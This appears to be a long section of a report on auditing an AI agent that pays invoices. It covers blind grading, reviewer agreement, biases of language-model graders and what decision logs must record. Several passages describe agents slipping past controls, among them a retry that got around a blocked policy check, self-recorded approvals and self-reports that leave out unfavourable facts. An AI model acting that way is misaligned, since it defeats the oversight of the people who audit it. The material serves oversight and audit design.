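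An agent that escalated every invoice would pass this rubric, so the standard should also say when escalation is unnecessary, for example when all the documents match and the supplier's details have not changed. Needless escalations waste staff time but do not lead to bad payments, so the auditor should count them separately.

### Why outcome and quality of decision come apart

The five criteria don't include the payment's outcome. Suppose an agent receives a request to change a supplier's bank details, and it holds the next invoice until an employee has phoned the number on file. The person who answers confirms the change, the documents match, and the agent pays $6,200. The company later learns that a thief had taken over the supplier's phone line. It has lost the money, but the decision was sound because neither the agent nor the employee had any sign of the fraud.

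Suppose the agent pays for 100 cartons when the delivery record shows 80, without looking into the difference. The other 20 arrive the next morning. The company loses nothing, but the decision was careless because the agent had no reason to expect the missing cartons.

Outcomes are particularly misleading when a safeguard protects against a rare event. Suppose that 1% of changes to bank details are fraudulent and that the agent skips all 40 call-backs required in a year, each for a payment to a different supplier. The chance that none of the 40 changes is fraudulent is 0.99^40, or about 67%. An auditor who looked only at losses would therefore find nothing wrong in about two years out of three, even though the agent never followed the rule.

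Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou likewise argue that, for operational decisions generally, a worse result after an action does not automatically establish fault, and an improvement may have had another cause. A good result can also make graders less likely to notice a bad process. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study by Mohammadi found that language models used as graders caught only 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct.

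Outcomes can still help the auditor choose which decisions to review. A supplier's complaint or a recovered overpayment may point to a type of invoice that the agent handles badly. But the reviewer should grade the agent's decisions on those invoices by the same rubric as any others, preferably without knowing how the decisions turned out.

### The PCAOB's experienced auditor

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard on how auditors document their work, is a precedent for using a competent reviewer who was not involved. It requires the documentation to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the procedures, their results, the evidence and the conclusions. Such an auditor has a reasonable understanding of audit activities and has studied the company's industry.

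The reviewer of the agent's decisions should be someone who knows how companies pay invoices but was not involved in these payments. An employee who works with a supplier every week might approve an odd invoice because "they always bill like that". An outsider would accept that explanation only if the company's records supported it.

Under AS 1215, however, the experienced auditor only has to be able to understand the work, and could do so while thinking the conclusion wrong. For a decision to be defensible, the reviewer must also find it reasonable. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou similarly distinguish a complete record, from which someone can reconstruct the decision, from a sufficient one, which shows that the decision had adequate support when the agent made it. The record of the $9,400 payment could be complete and still show that the agent had no basis for paying.

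AS 1215 covers the auditor's working papers, not the company's records of its agent, so it applies to the agent's decisions only by analogy. But in an audit under PCAOB standards, it applies directly to the grading. The papers must show who graded which decisions and when. Work that takes more judgement needs more documentation. On significant matters, the auditor must also keep information that contradicts the final conclusion and record disagreements within the team.

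If an auditor's papers have a gap, the PCAOB does not accept an oral explanation alone as persuasive evidence that the work was done, although such an explanation may clarify other written evidence. An auditor should be at least as cautious about an explanation that an agent produces months after a payment.

### Grading without seeing the agent's answer

Even with a written standard, a reviewer who sees that the agent paid an invoice may be inclined to agree. COSO lists this tendency to over-rely on AI output, called automation bias, among the risks of using AI for judgements. The remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer.

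For each sampled invoice, a member of the audit team prepares a file of what the company's systems contained at the time of the decision. The preparer should take this directly from the systems, not from the material the agent retrieved. If the agent's searches missed the change of bank details, a reviewer who saw only their results would miss it too. The preparer leaves out the agent's action, its stated reason and everything that happened later.

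Before seeing what the agent did, the reviewer writes down which actions would be acceptable. There may be more than one, since a competent person might either hold an ambiguous invoice or escalate it. The reviewer then looks at what the agent did and grades it on the criteria that concern its steps, such as whether it obtained the facts. A second reviewer grades the same case without seeing the first reviewer's marks.

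Researchers who evaluate agents use similar methods. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, two people labelled the cases independently, without seeing the model grader's output. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, checks its annotators' labels against those a reviewer gave before seeing their work.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

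If the two reviewers often disagree, the deviation rate depends on which of them did the grading. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which they gave the same grade, but this share can be high by chance when nearly every decision passes. Two reviewers who each passed 90% of invoices at random would agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

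κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 of the agent's decisions:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 85 + 5 = 90 decisions, so p_o = 0.90. By chance, both would pass a decision with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so p_e = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Of the 15 decisions that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only five.

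*AgentLTL* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It compared a language model's verdicts with an automatic check of whether agents' answers rested on the information they had retrieved. Over 1,917 records, the two agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.09. The automatic check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model 6.4%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

How well people agree seems to depend partly on how specific the question is. In *PROBE* (2026), two people independently judged whether agents had violated specific written policies and disagreed on one of 208 cases. Both had co-written the paper, so they may have understood the policies better than outside reviewers would. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked people a vaguer question, which of two answers was better. The two annotators they retained agreed on 66.5% of 400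 cases, with a kappa of 0.48.

If kappa is low, the auditor should review the cases on which the reviewers disagreed. If most of the disputes concern contrary evidence, that criterion probably needs clearer wording, and the reviewers need to grade again once it is revised. If the disputes are scattered across criteria, one reviewer may be careless or the invoices may be hard to grade. When deviations are rare, one or two cases can change kappa a lot, so the auditor should report the full table of grades with it. A third reviewer can settle the remaining disputes, but the auditor should keep the original grades on file.

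High agreement between reviewers does not prove that their grades are right. Two reviewers from the same department may both wrongly believe that small suppliers are exempt from the call-back rule. They would then pass the same bad payments, and kappa would be high.

### Language models as graders

Two people can grade a hundred decisions carefully, but not 40,000. A company or auditor might use a language model, known in the research literature as an LLM judge, to apply the rubric to every decision. Recent studies show that the accuracy of LLM judges varies widely with the question they are given.

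The clearest failure is in *PROBE*. The two people agreed on 207 cases and found violations in 20% of them, but the model reported violations in 77%. It raised 121 false alarms and missed four real violations, so only about one in four of its reports was correct. For one policy that the researchers classed as critical, none of its reports were correct. An auditor who relied on the model's grades would have overstated the deviation rate almost fourfold. Because it missed few real violations, the model might still have been useful as a filter, but people would have had to read about three-quarters of the cases.

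Other graders do much better on narrow questions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* required a grader to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 against the human labels and to have no more than 15% of its accusations of lying rejected by the human consensus. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. GPT-5.1 reached a kappa of about 0.82 over the 60 cases, and people rejected 9.3% of its accusations.

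*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) shows both results in one study. It compared the judgments of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 with the majority view of three people on 200 cases from software-writing agents. The models agreed strongly with people on limited checks, such as which files the agent had read. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through long logs. For the invoice agent, this suggests giving a model grader one criterion at a time and leaving people to judge whether the decision as a whole was reasonable.

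A model grader that performs well on one agent's decisions may not perform well on another's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a grader's error rates can depend on the records it reads, and recommends correcting for those rates only where people have checked the grader on that kind of record. The full procedure had not yet been run on real agents.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of deviations and wrongly fails 5% of good decisions by the old version of the invoice agent. If the true deviation rate is D, the grader will fail 0.90D + 0.05(1 − D) of all decisions, so the auditor can calculate D from the share that fail. Suppose the new version, after the vendor's update, writes longer records and the grader wrongly fails 10% of its good decisions. With a true deviation rate of 2%, the grader now fails 11.6% of all decisions. An auditor who still assumes the 5% error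 rate would calculate a deviation rate of 7.8%, almost four times the true one. The auditor therefore needs a new set of human grades for each version of the agent.

### Bias towards similar models

A model grader may also be more lenient towards its own answers or those of related models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that this happens even with a pass-or-fail rubric. They had 12 models produce answers and grade them against criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" or whether code passed a test. For criteria the answers had failed, they measured how often each grader wrongly passed its own answers compared with those of unrelated models.

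On the coding tests, most graders wrongly passed their own failures significantly more often. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 graded 97% of the criteria correctly overall, so its ratio probably compares two small error rates and needs careful interpretation. Two of the 12 models, Gemma 12B and Qwen 235B, had ratios slightly below 1. On the instruction-following tests, the bias was weaker and was statistically significant for only two models.

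Pombal and colleagues also studied a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. They had no program to determine the right answers, so they used the majority view of five models. On this benchmark, the bias was stronger for negative criteria, which describe a fault. A simple precaution for the auditor is to ask a model grader whether the agent "addressed the contrary evidence" rather than whether it "ignored the contrary evidence".

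Graders also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues had four families of older open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) make 9,312 judgements between pairs of answers. A grader might prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different graders treated the same family's answers. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own grader than from the others. The order of the answers mattered even more, with 55.4% of verdicts changing when the researchers swapped them. This order effect doesn't arise when a grader assesses one decision at a time.

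*Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after adjusting for answer quality, GPT and Claude graders favoured answers from models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. An auditor cannot know in advance whether a particular grader will have this bias, so it is sensible to choose one from a different family than the agent's model. This requires the vendor to disclose which model its agent uses. *AgentLTL* took the more limited precaution of using a grader that was not one of the models it evaluated.

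### Cross-checking with several models

COSO suggests another safeguard, multi-model validation, which compares a model's outputs with those of other independent AI models or fixed algorithms. The method relies on different models making different mistakes, so that one will catch what another misses. Two studies from 2026 measured how far this is true.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on sets of 1,000 language questions, most of which asked whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k graders make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes carry roughly as much information as those of

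n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent graders. A correlation of 0 means that one grader's errors tell us nothing about another's, and 1 means that they all err on exactly the same cases. On the main set r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. They all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent graders of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

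Choosing models from different companies did not prevent similar errors. The three pairs of models whose errors were most similar each came from two companies. A majority vote did not help much either. On the main set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. The best member beat the panel on the other two sets of language questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent graders. Adding weaker models brought in more independent errors, and a mixed group of 11 was worth 3.8 independent graders. The mixed group was slightly less accurate than the three leading models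 on these pairs, at 91.5% against 93.3%, but did better on a second dataset about safety.

Neither study graded the decisions of an agent that pays invoices, and some of Kohli's questions were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so the exact figures may not hold for audits of such an agent. But both studies cast doubt on the independence that COSO's suggestion relies on, and an auditor should not count three matching verdicts from leading models as three pieces of evidence.

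Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 91% of the questions where all nine models agreed, but on only 63% of those where at least one gave a different answer. An auditor can therefore send disputed decisions to people first. COSO also suggests comparison with a fixed algorithm, which is more promising than agreement between models because there is no reason to expect a program that searches for a missing call-back to share a language model's errors.

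If people review only the decisions on which the models disagree, they will miss any kind of bad payment that all the models overlook. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the graders' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For the invoice agent, the auditor can build this set by having people blindly grade a random sample of all decisions, including those that every model passed.

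## What to record at each decision

Reviewers can grade a decision only on the evidence the company kept. If nobody stored the delivery record as it stood on the day of a payment, an auditor cannot establish months later whether the agent ignored a shortage. The company therefore has to choose what to store before the year under audit begins. It can list the questions an auditor will ask and identify the fields needed to answer them.

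### Five questions behind a verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach about an agent's action. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the supporting records from alteration. Responsibility is often a chain. For the $9,400 payment, it runs from the payment software to the agent and on to the manager who authorised the agent to pay. The context includes the change of bank details three days earlier, and the finding is a violation, because nobody had called the supplier.

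Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the records. Nian and colleagues call these properties dimensions of auditability and define two metrics for each. Suppose the agent took five actions on this invoice. It opened the order, the delivery record and the supplier's record. It then sent a payment request, which the payment software refused because the order number was missing, and sent a corrected request, which went through. The company's activity log contains the successful payment in full. It omits the refused request, and for the three look-ups it contains the tool's name and the time but not the search terms or the results.

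| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics | This log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate (share of relevant actions in the record); record fidelity (share of the needed fields for each action covered) | 4 of 5 actions; 62.5% of fields |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage (share of phases in the record); gap burden (how much is missing) | 2 of 3 phases; 1 step missing |
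| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Structural policy decidability rate (share of rules the record can decide); audit detection latency (delay before a violation becomes detectable) | 1 of 3 rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness (share of actions with a full chain of responsibility); attribution chain depth (average length of the chain recovered) | 0 of 5 actions |
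| Evidence integrity | Can others trust the record? | Integrity strength (protection against alteration); verification cost (time needed to check it) | Depends on who can edit the log |

To reconstruct an action here, an auditor needs four fields: the tool, the time, the arguments (the values the agent passed to the tool) and the result. The log has two of these fields for each of the three look-ups and all four for the payment, so its record fidelity is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4, or 62.5%. Coverage and fidelity need separate metrics because a log can include every action but record only that a tool ran.

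Leaving out the refused request can change how the whole run looks, even though it is only one step. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent changed the text, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only those two actions cannot tell a routine run from a retry that got around the check. The invoice agent's refused request was harmless, but an auditor could not establish that from the log.

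In this example, the company has payment rules on the amount limit, the match and the call-back, but an auditor can check only the first from the log. Checking the match requires the look-up results, and checking the call-back requires the date the bank details changed. The record of responsibility is also incomplete for every action, because the log includes the agent's account but not the manager who gave the agent authority.

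Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if coverage, fidelity, decidability, attribution and integrity all reach thresholds that the organisation sets. They offer no method for choosing the thresholds and have not yet carried out a complete audit with the framework. Most of their supporting evidence comes from their own tools. An auditor can still use the five criteria as a checklist, even without thresholds.

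### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

When an auditor applies a machine-checkable rule to the records, the result is complied, violated or undecidable. *Auditable Agents* states in Proposition 1 that if the rule needs a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can decide from the records whether the agent complied, however much else the company logged.

The proof starts by pooling all the fields that the records preserve about every step of the run that could bear on the rule. The rule is decidable only if this pool contains every field the rule needs. If a needed field is missing from every record, it is also missing from the pool, so the rule is undecidable. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it means that adding more records of the same kind won't make the rule decidable.

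To check whether the agent followed the call-back rule, an auditor needs the date of the supplier's latest change of bank details, the dates of payments since then, and the time of any call. Suppose the log of the $9,400 payment contains the amount, the account, the time, the agent's full explanation and a note that no call took place, but not the date of the change. The auditor cannot tell whether a call was due, because the rule doesn't require one for a supplier whose details have not changed for years. Logging every word the agent produced would not solve this problem.

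The missing date can come from another system. If the company's supplier file keeps a dated history of changes, the auditor can combine it with the payment log and find the violation. If the file overwrites the old account number with the new one, the date may be impossible to recover later, so the auditor should ask at the start of the year whether the file keeps a dated history.

The necessary fields also depend on what the agent did. If the agent had held the invoice, it would have complied with the call-back rule whatever the date of the change, so an auditor would not need that date to check compliance with the rule. An auditor can go through the written standard rule by rule, list the fields needed for each possible action, and check that some system keeps each one. For example, checking the rule against splitting invoices requires records that link every payment to its original invoice,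 because otherwise two payments of $8,000 on the same invoice would look like two ordinary purchases.

Blank fields are also ambiguous. An empty call field may mean that nobody called, or that an employee called and forgot to record it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their metric for phases cannot distinguish a phase that didn't happen from one that wasn't recorded, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Similarly, an entry reading "call register searched, no call found" is better evidence than a blank field.

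The proposition covers only rules a program can check, which Nian and colleagues call structural policies. For judgements, such as whether the warehouse email explained the four missing cartons, the record must contain the email itself so a reviewer can read it.

### What a compliance verdict leaves out

The verdict does not include the reason for the action. A company could satisfy all five dimensions without storing any explanations, and it would then have little evidence of what caused a bad payment.

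*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) makes a similar point about research computing, where a model may choose which simulation to run next. A record that task B followed task A does not explain why the model chose B over C. Alnasir would record at least the model version, the input it received, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. For the invoice agent, an auditor can obtain all of these except the decision rule, because the agent has none that anyone can read. The nearest substitutes are the written instructions and the exact model version, which together let someone rerun the decision.

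*Brain API* (2026) tested how much a record of alternatives adds to an audit. The Brain API system ranks the possible ways to carry out a request, removes those that policy forbids, and stores the whole selection. The paper used six questions an auditor might ask to compare this record with the log of a conventional checker, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. On average, an auditor could answer all six from Brain API's record and two from the checker's log. Of the four that the log left unanswered, two were about alternatives, one was about which of several capabilities the system had chosen, and one was about whether an auditor could derive the decision again from the record.

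The perfect score is unsurprising because the questions and the record come from the same paper. Deriving the decision again also depends on the system's fixed rule of taking the highest-ranked option that passed policy. An auditor can confirm that the system followed this rule, but that doesn't show whether the ranking was sensible. The invoice agent has no such rule, so a list of its options would not be enough to reproduce its choice.

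### A complete record of the $9,400 payment

In the record below, we assume that the company had put the call-back rule in the agent's instructions, that the vendor's update had already taken effect, and that the agent retrieved the change of bank details before paying. These details were not specified earlier in the example.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
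| Case and agent | Invoice 28,164; invoice agent, using its own service account | Which decision is this, and which system made it? | Invoice system |
| Authority delegated | Agent may pay up to $10,000 alone; head of accounts payable set the limit on January 5 | Was this the agent's decision to make? | Access-control system |
| Instructions and policy in force | Instructions, version 12, and payment policy, version 5, with full text; both require a call-back | Which rules applied that day? | Document store |
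| Model and configuration | Vendor's updated model; temperature; tools available | Which version made the decision? | Vendor's service and configuration store |
| Context seen | Full text sent to the model, including the supplier's record with a change of bank details on September 11 | What information did the agent have? | Gateway between the agent and the model |
| Tool calls | Three look-ups and two payment requests, with arguments, results and times | What did the agent check and do? | The tools |
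| Blocked attempts and retries | First payment request refused for lack of an order number; second accepted | Did the agent get round a control? | Payment software |
| Checks and outcomes | Amount limit: passed. Call-back: no automatic check exists; call register searched, no call found | Which controls operated? | Payment software and call register |
| Approvals | None requested, none given | Did a person accept the decision? | Approval system |
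| Stated reason | Invoice matches the order and delivery record and is within the limit | What explanation did the agent give? | Only the agent |
| Alternatives considered | None mentioned | Did the agent weigh holding or escalating the invoice? | Only the agent |
| Action and effect | Paid $9,400 to the new account on September 14; bank confirmed the transfer | What happened? | Payment software and bank |

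With this record, an auditor can use the dates and the call register to establish the violation, and can also rule out some causes. The change of bank details appears in the context, so the agent's search did not fail. The auditor can search the same text for a planted claim that the call had already taken place. If there is none, the most likely remaining explanation is that the model had the relevant fact and paid anyway. The company can test whether that fact influenced the decision by running a replay, but only because it stored the full context, the instructions and the version.

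The context field must contain the full text the model received. A summary, or a list of the documents the agent opened, would not show that a long supplier history had been cut off before the latest entry. Even the full text doesn't show what the agent should have obtained. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, also hold parties responsible for what they should reasonably have known, so that none can avoid responsibility by keeping incomplete documentation. If the agent had never opened the supplier's file, the proof of its mistake would be in that file as it stood on September 14, so the company must be able to restore that version.

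Few companies will keep all these fields in one file. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes separate documents for the evidence, the arguments and the decision, with a shared session identifier so that an auditor can retrieve them together. It also proposes that the software reject any record of a human intervention that lacks a named reviewer, the model and prompt versions, or a rationale. For the invoice agent, the shared identifier could combine the invoice number with a run number, to distinguish separate decisions about the same invoice.

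### Who writes each field

Only the agent can supply its stated reason and the alternatives it says it considered. The software can record that the agent could have paid, held or escalated the invoice, but not which of these it weighed. The company should take every other field in the table from other systems, because an agent that overlooked a fact may also leave it out of its own log.

Approvals need particular care because agents often record their own, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out. The paper recommends that anyone making a claim about an agent name the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim and who writes those records. It also distinguishes a logged confirmation from a grant that applies to specific arguments, such as an amount and an account number. Suppose an employee clicks "yes" when the agent asks whether to pay a supplier. If the log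 records only "confirmed", the auditor cannot tell whether the employee knew the amount or the account. An approval from a separate system for $9,400 to a particular account number would show both, and it would become invalid if the agent later changed the account.

When a system writes each field also matters. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends that an agent log its reasoning before each tool call. An explanation written before the payment cannot draw on what happened later, although it may still fail to reflect what produced the decision. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes requiring high-risk systems to record the authorisation before any money moves, and the result in a second, linked record. A log written only after the payment could show that a check passed, but could not prove that the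 check happened before the payment.

FINOS notes that some models, such as OpenAI's o1, generate reasoning that the vendor does not return to the customer. A company that uses such a model can store only the visible explanation in the agent's reasoning field. FINOS advises the company to document this limitation, and an auditor should not treat the visible text as the model's complete reasoning.

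### How published schemas compare

Several organisations and researchers have published lists of what to log. They agree more on inputs, tool calls and outcomes than on authority, refused attempts and reasons.

Where generative AI affects areas of significant impact, COSO asks for logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins in its guidance on technology controls. In its guidance on information, it adds inputs, source references and confidence scores. COSO describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork", and says documentation should be enough to show what someone evaluated, who approved it and when it changed.

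FINOS sorts logging into four tiers. Tier 0 retains almost nothing and suits low-stakes work under human oversight, where a data leak would be worse than a missing audit trail. Tier 1 records data flows, tool calls and decisions, which is enough to reconstruct what happened but not why. Tier 2 adds explicit reasoning, with confidence scores and alternatives when feasible. Tier 3 adds detailed context and protection against tampering, and FINOS recommends it for high-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems. An agent that pays invoices on its own probably needs Tier 3.

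Sharif's document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft expires in February 2027 and is not an adopted standard. It defines 12 mandatory fields and a longer list of optional ones. To protect privacy, it replaces most content with hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a text. Anyone who has the original text can confirm that it produces the same hash, but nobody can read the text from the hash.

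| Field | COSO's two lists | FINOS, Tier 3 | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority delegated | No | No specific field | Partly: trust level and method of authorisation |
| Instructions and policy | Prompts and system messages | Business rules and policies considered | Optional policy identifier |
| Model version | Yes | No specific field | Optional; agent's software version is mandatory |
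| Context seen | Inputs and source references | All input data, with sources and times | Optional hash |
| Tool calls | Plugins used | Tools, parameters and reasons for choosing them | Tool name, with hashes of parameters and results |
| Blocked attempts | No | Guardrail violations and exceptions | "Denied" outcome, with optional reasons |
| Human approvals | Not in the lists | Human input and approvals | Optional record of overrides |
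| Stated reason | No | Yes | Optional hash |
| Alternatives | No | Where possible, with reasons for rejection | Optional count |

None of these would be enough by itself for auditing the $9,400 payment. A company that followed COSO's lists literally would know which plugins the agent used but might not keep what they returned. Sharif's draft makes the model's identity optional, and without it the auditor could not calculate separate deviation rates before and after the vendor's update. The auditor also could not tell from the draft's hashes whether the agent had seen the change of bank details. Sharif allows companies to keep the original data in a separate, restricted system linked by record number, and an audit of decisions requires that system.

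*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) covers authority in more detail than the other proposals. Its architecture makes one decision about each action, then enforces it through an organisation's network, identity, device and data controls. The evidence record contains the chain of delegation, the decision, the policy clauses behind it and reports from the controls that enforced it. Each person or agent in the chain may pass on only part of their own authority. If a manager with a $10,000 limit delegated to the invoice agent, and that agent used a second agent to send payments, an auditor could check that the second agent's limit was no higher than $10,000. The record is better evidence of an agent's authority than of why it acted, because the architecture governs what agents may do, not how their models reason.

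*PROV-AGENT* (2025) focuses on the links between records. It extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. PROV represents things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or software responsible. *PROV-AGENT* connects an agent's prompts, responses and decisions to the surrounding workflow and to later results. If the company discovered that a supplier's record was forged, an auditor could use such links to look for every payment that relied on it.

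Two schemas divide the record in ways that help a reviewer. *ClinGuard* (2026), a paper on clinical coordination, separates an envelope from a payload. The envelope establishes that an entry is authentic and in the right order. The payload contains the context, the agent's proposal, the critique of that proposal and the resulting action. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a schema with six groups of properties, one of which records human overrides as evidence that people exercised independent judgement. By the paper's standard, a record is adequate only if someone can use it to reconstruct both the decision and its context.

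*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes developers responsible for building the logging system, and the organisations that deploy agents responsible for configuring and protecting it. It recommends recording rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A log can show that the agent retrieved the change of bank details, but not how much that information influenced the decision. Anything the agent writes about that influence is a claim to test and belongs with its stated reason.

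### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or serve as safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that decides on consumer loans would normally be classed as high-risk, but one that only pays suppliers normally would not.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to monitor the system's operation and keep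 the logs that the deployer controls. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The six-month minimum appears in Articles 19 and 26, not in Article 12 as Sharif's draft states.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Sharif's draft of August 19 still gives the original date.

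The three articles require records of events but not of reasons. Article 12 lists fields only for certain biometric identification systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. FINOS says that Tier 3 satisfies Article 12 and that Tiers 0 and 1 do not. Tier 1 could well fall short, since it does not explicitly include refused actions or human interventions. But a company could add those events without recording any reasoning, so the lack of explanations alone would not put Tier 1 in breach of Article 12.

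A separate provision, Article 86, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would be difficult without good records, but the article does not require a log of the model's reasoning. An auditor who wants to know why an agent acted should agree with the deployer on the fields it needs to record, because the deployer can comply with the Act's logging rules without recording them.

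### Storage, personal data and retention

Complete records take up little space for many business processes. If each invoice's record took one megabyte, including copies of the documents, 40,000 invoices a year would need 40 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. An agent that made 40 million decisions would need 40 terabytes at the same record size, and searching them would take more planning. The company can save space by storing each version of the instructions once and referring to it by number. This also works for supplier records, but only if the supplier file preserves old versions.

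FINOS warns that detailed logging also makes the model more expensive to run, because the agent has to generate more reasoning. Recording tool calls can be less of a burden. Nian and colleagues report that their tool Aegis, which checks and records each call before it runs, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Few users would notice this, since a model usually takes at least a second to respond. They measured the delay over 1,000 consecutive calls, so a company with heavier traffic should run its own test.

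Personal data is a harder problem. Invoices and emails can contain names, phone numbers and the bank details of people who trade under their own names. European data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose. Nian and colleagues recognise that this conflicts with keeping detailed audit records, and say they have not established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

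Hashing only partly protects personal data, because someone could compute the hash of every possible short bank account number and look for a match. Sharif therefore treats hashed records as potentially personal data. Under the draft, when someone exercises the right to erasure, a "tombstone" replaces the record's content. It preserves the record's place in the sequence and, where available, a hash of the deleted content. An auditor could use that hash to check whether a surviving copy matches the deleted content, but could not grade the decision from the tombstone alone. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the law requires a company to keep, so a company should find out which records these cover before deleting anything.

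Another option is to store only the facts needed to check a rule, instead of the sensitive values. To check the call-back rule, an auditor needs to know that the supplier's account changed on September 11 and that the payment went to the new account, but does not need either account number. The company could keep those two facts for years and delete the numbers sooner. After the deletion, however, nobody could replay the full decision or answer a question that the company did not foresee. The company would do better to keep complete records, with strict limits on access, until the audit is over and then reduce them to such facts.

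The minimum retention periods are too short for an annual audit. Suppose an external auditor tests the year's payments the following February. A company that deleted its records after six months would have nothing from before August. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, but the company would still have deleted the records of January's payments before the auditor arrived. The company should keep each record at least until the auditor has finished the year's work and resolved any disputes. If it deletes records earlier, the auditor has to take the samples and copy the evidence during the year.

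## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

The auditor has to test the records before using them to judge any decision, because a log can be unreliable even if the company has kept every record it made. The logging software may have failed for an afternoon, the agent may have sent some payments by a route that nobody logged, or someone may have edited the file. For example, if an employee added a call to the register in December and dated it September 13, the $9,400 payment would appear to comply with the call-back rule, and even a careful reviewer would pass it.

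### What the draft of ISA 500 would require

The IAASB published its draft revision of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, on August 5, 2026, and comments close on December 15. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, summarises the changes in its consultation paper *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The draft would require auditors to evaluate, rather than just consider, whether information is relevant and reliable. Information can be reliable without being relevant, as when an auditor has a reliable list of payment amounts but needs to know whether anyone phoned the supplier.

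The draft also states that information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor applies procedures to it. On this view, the invoice agent's log is still only information when the company hands it over.

The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. For the invoice agent's log, accuracy might mean that each recorded amount equals what the bank paid, and completeness that every payment has a record. A record is authentic if it came from the system listed as its source and nobody has changed it since. An agent's account of its own work could be authentic and still biased if the agent left out facts that counted against paying.

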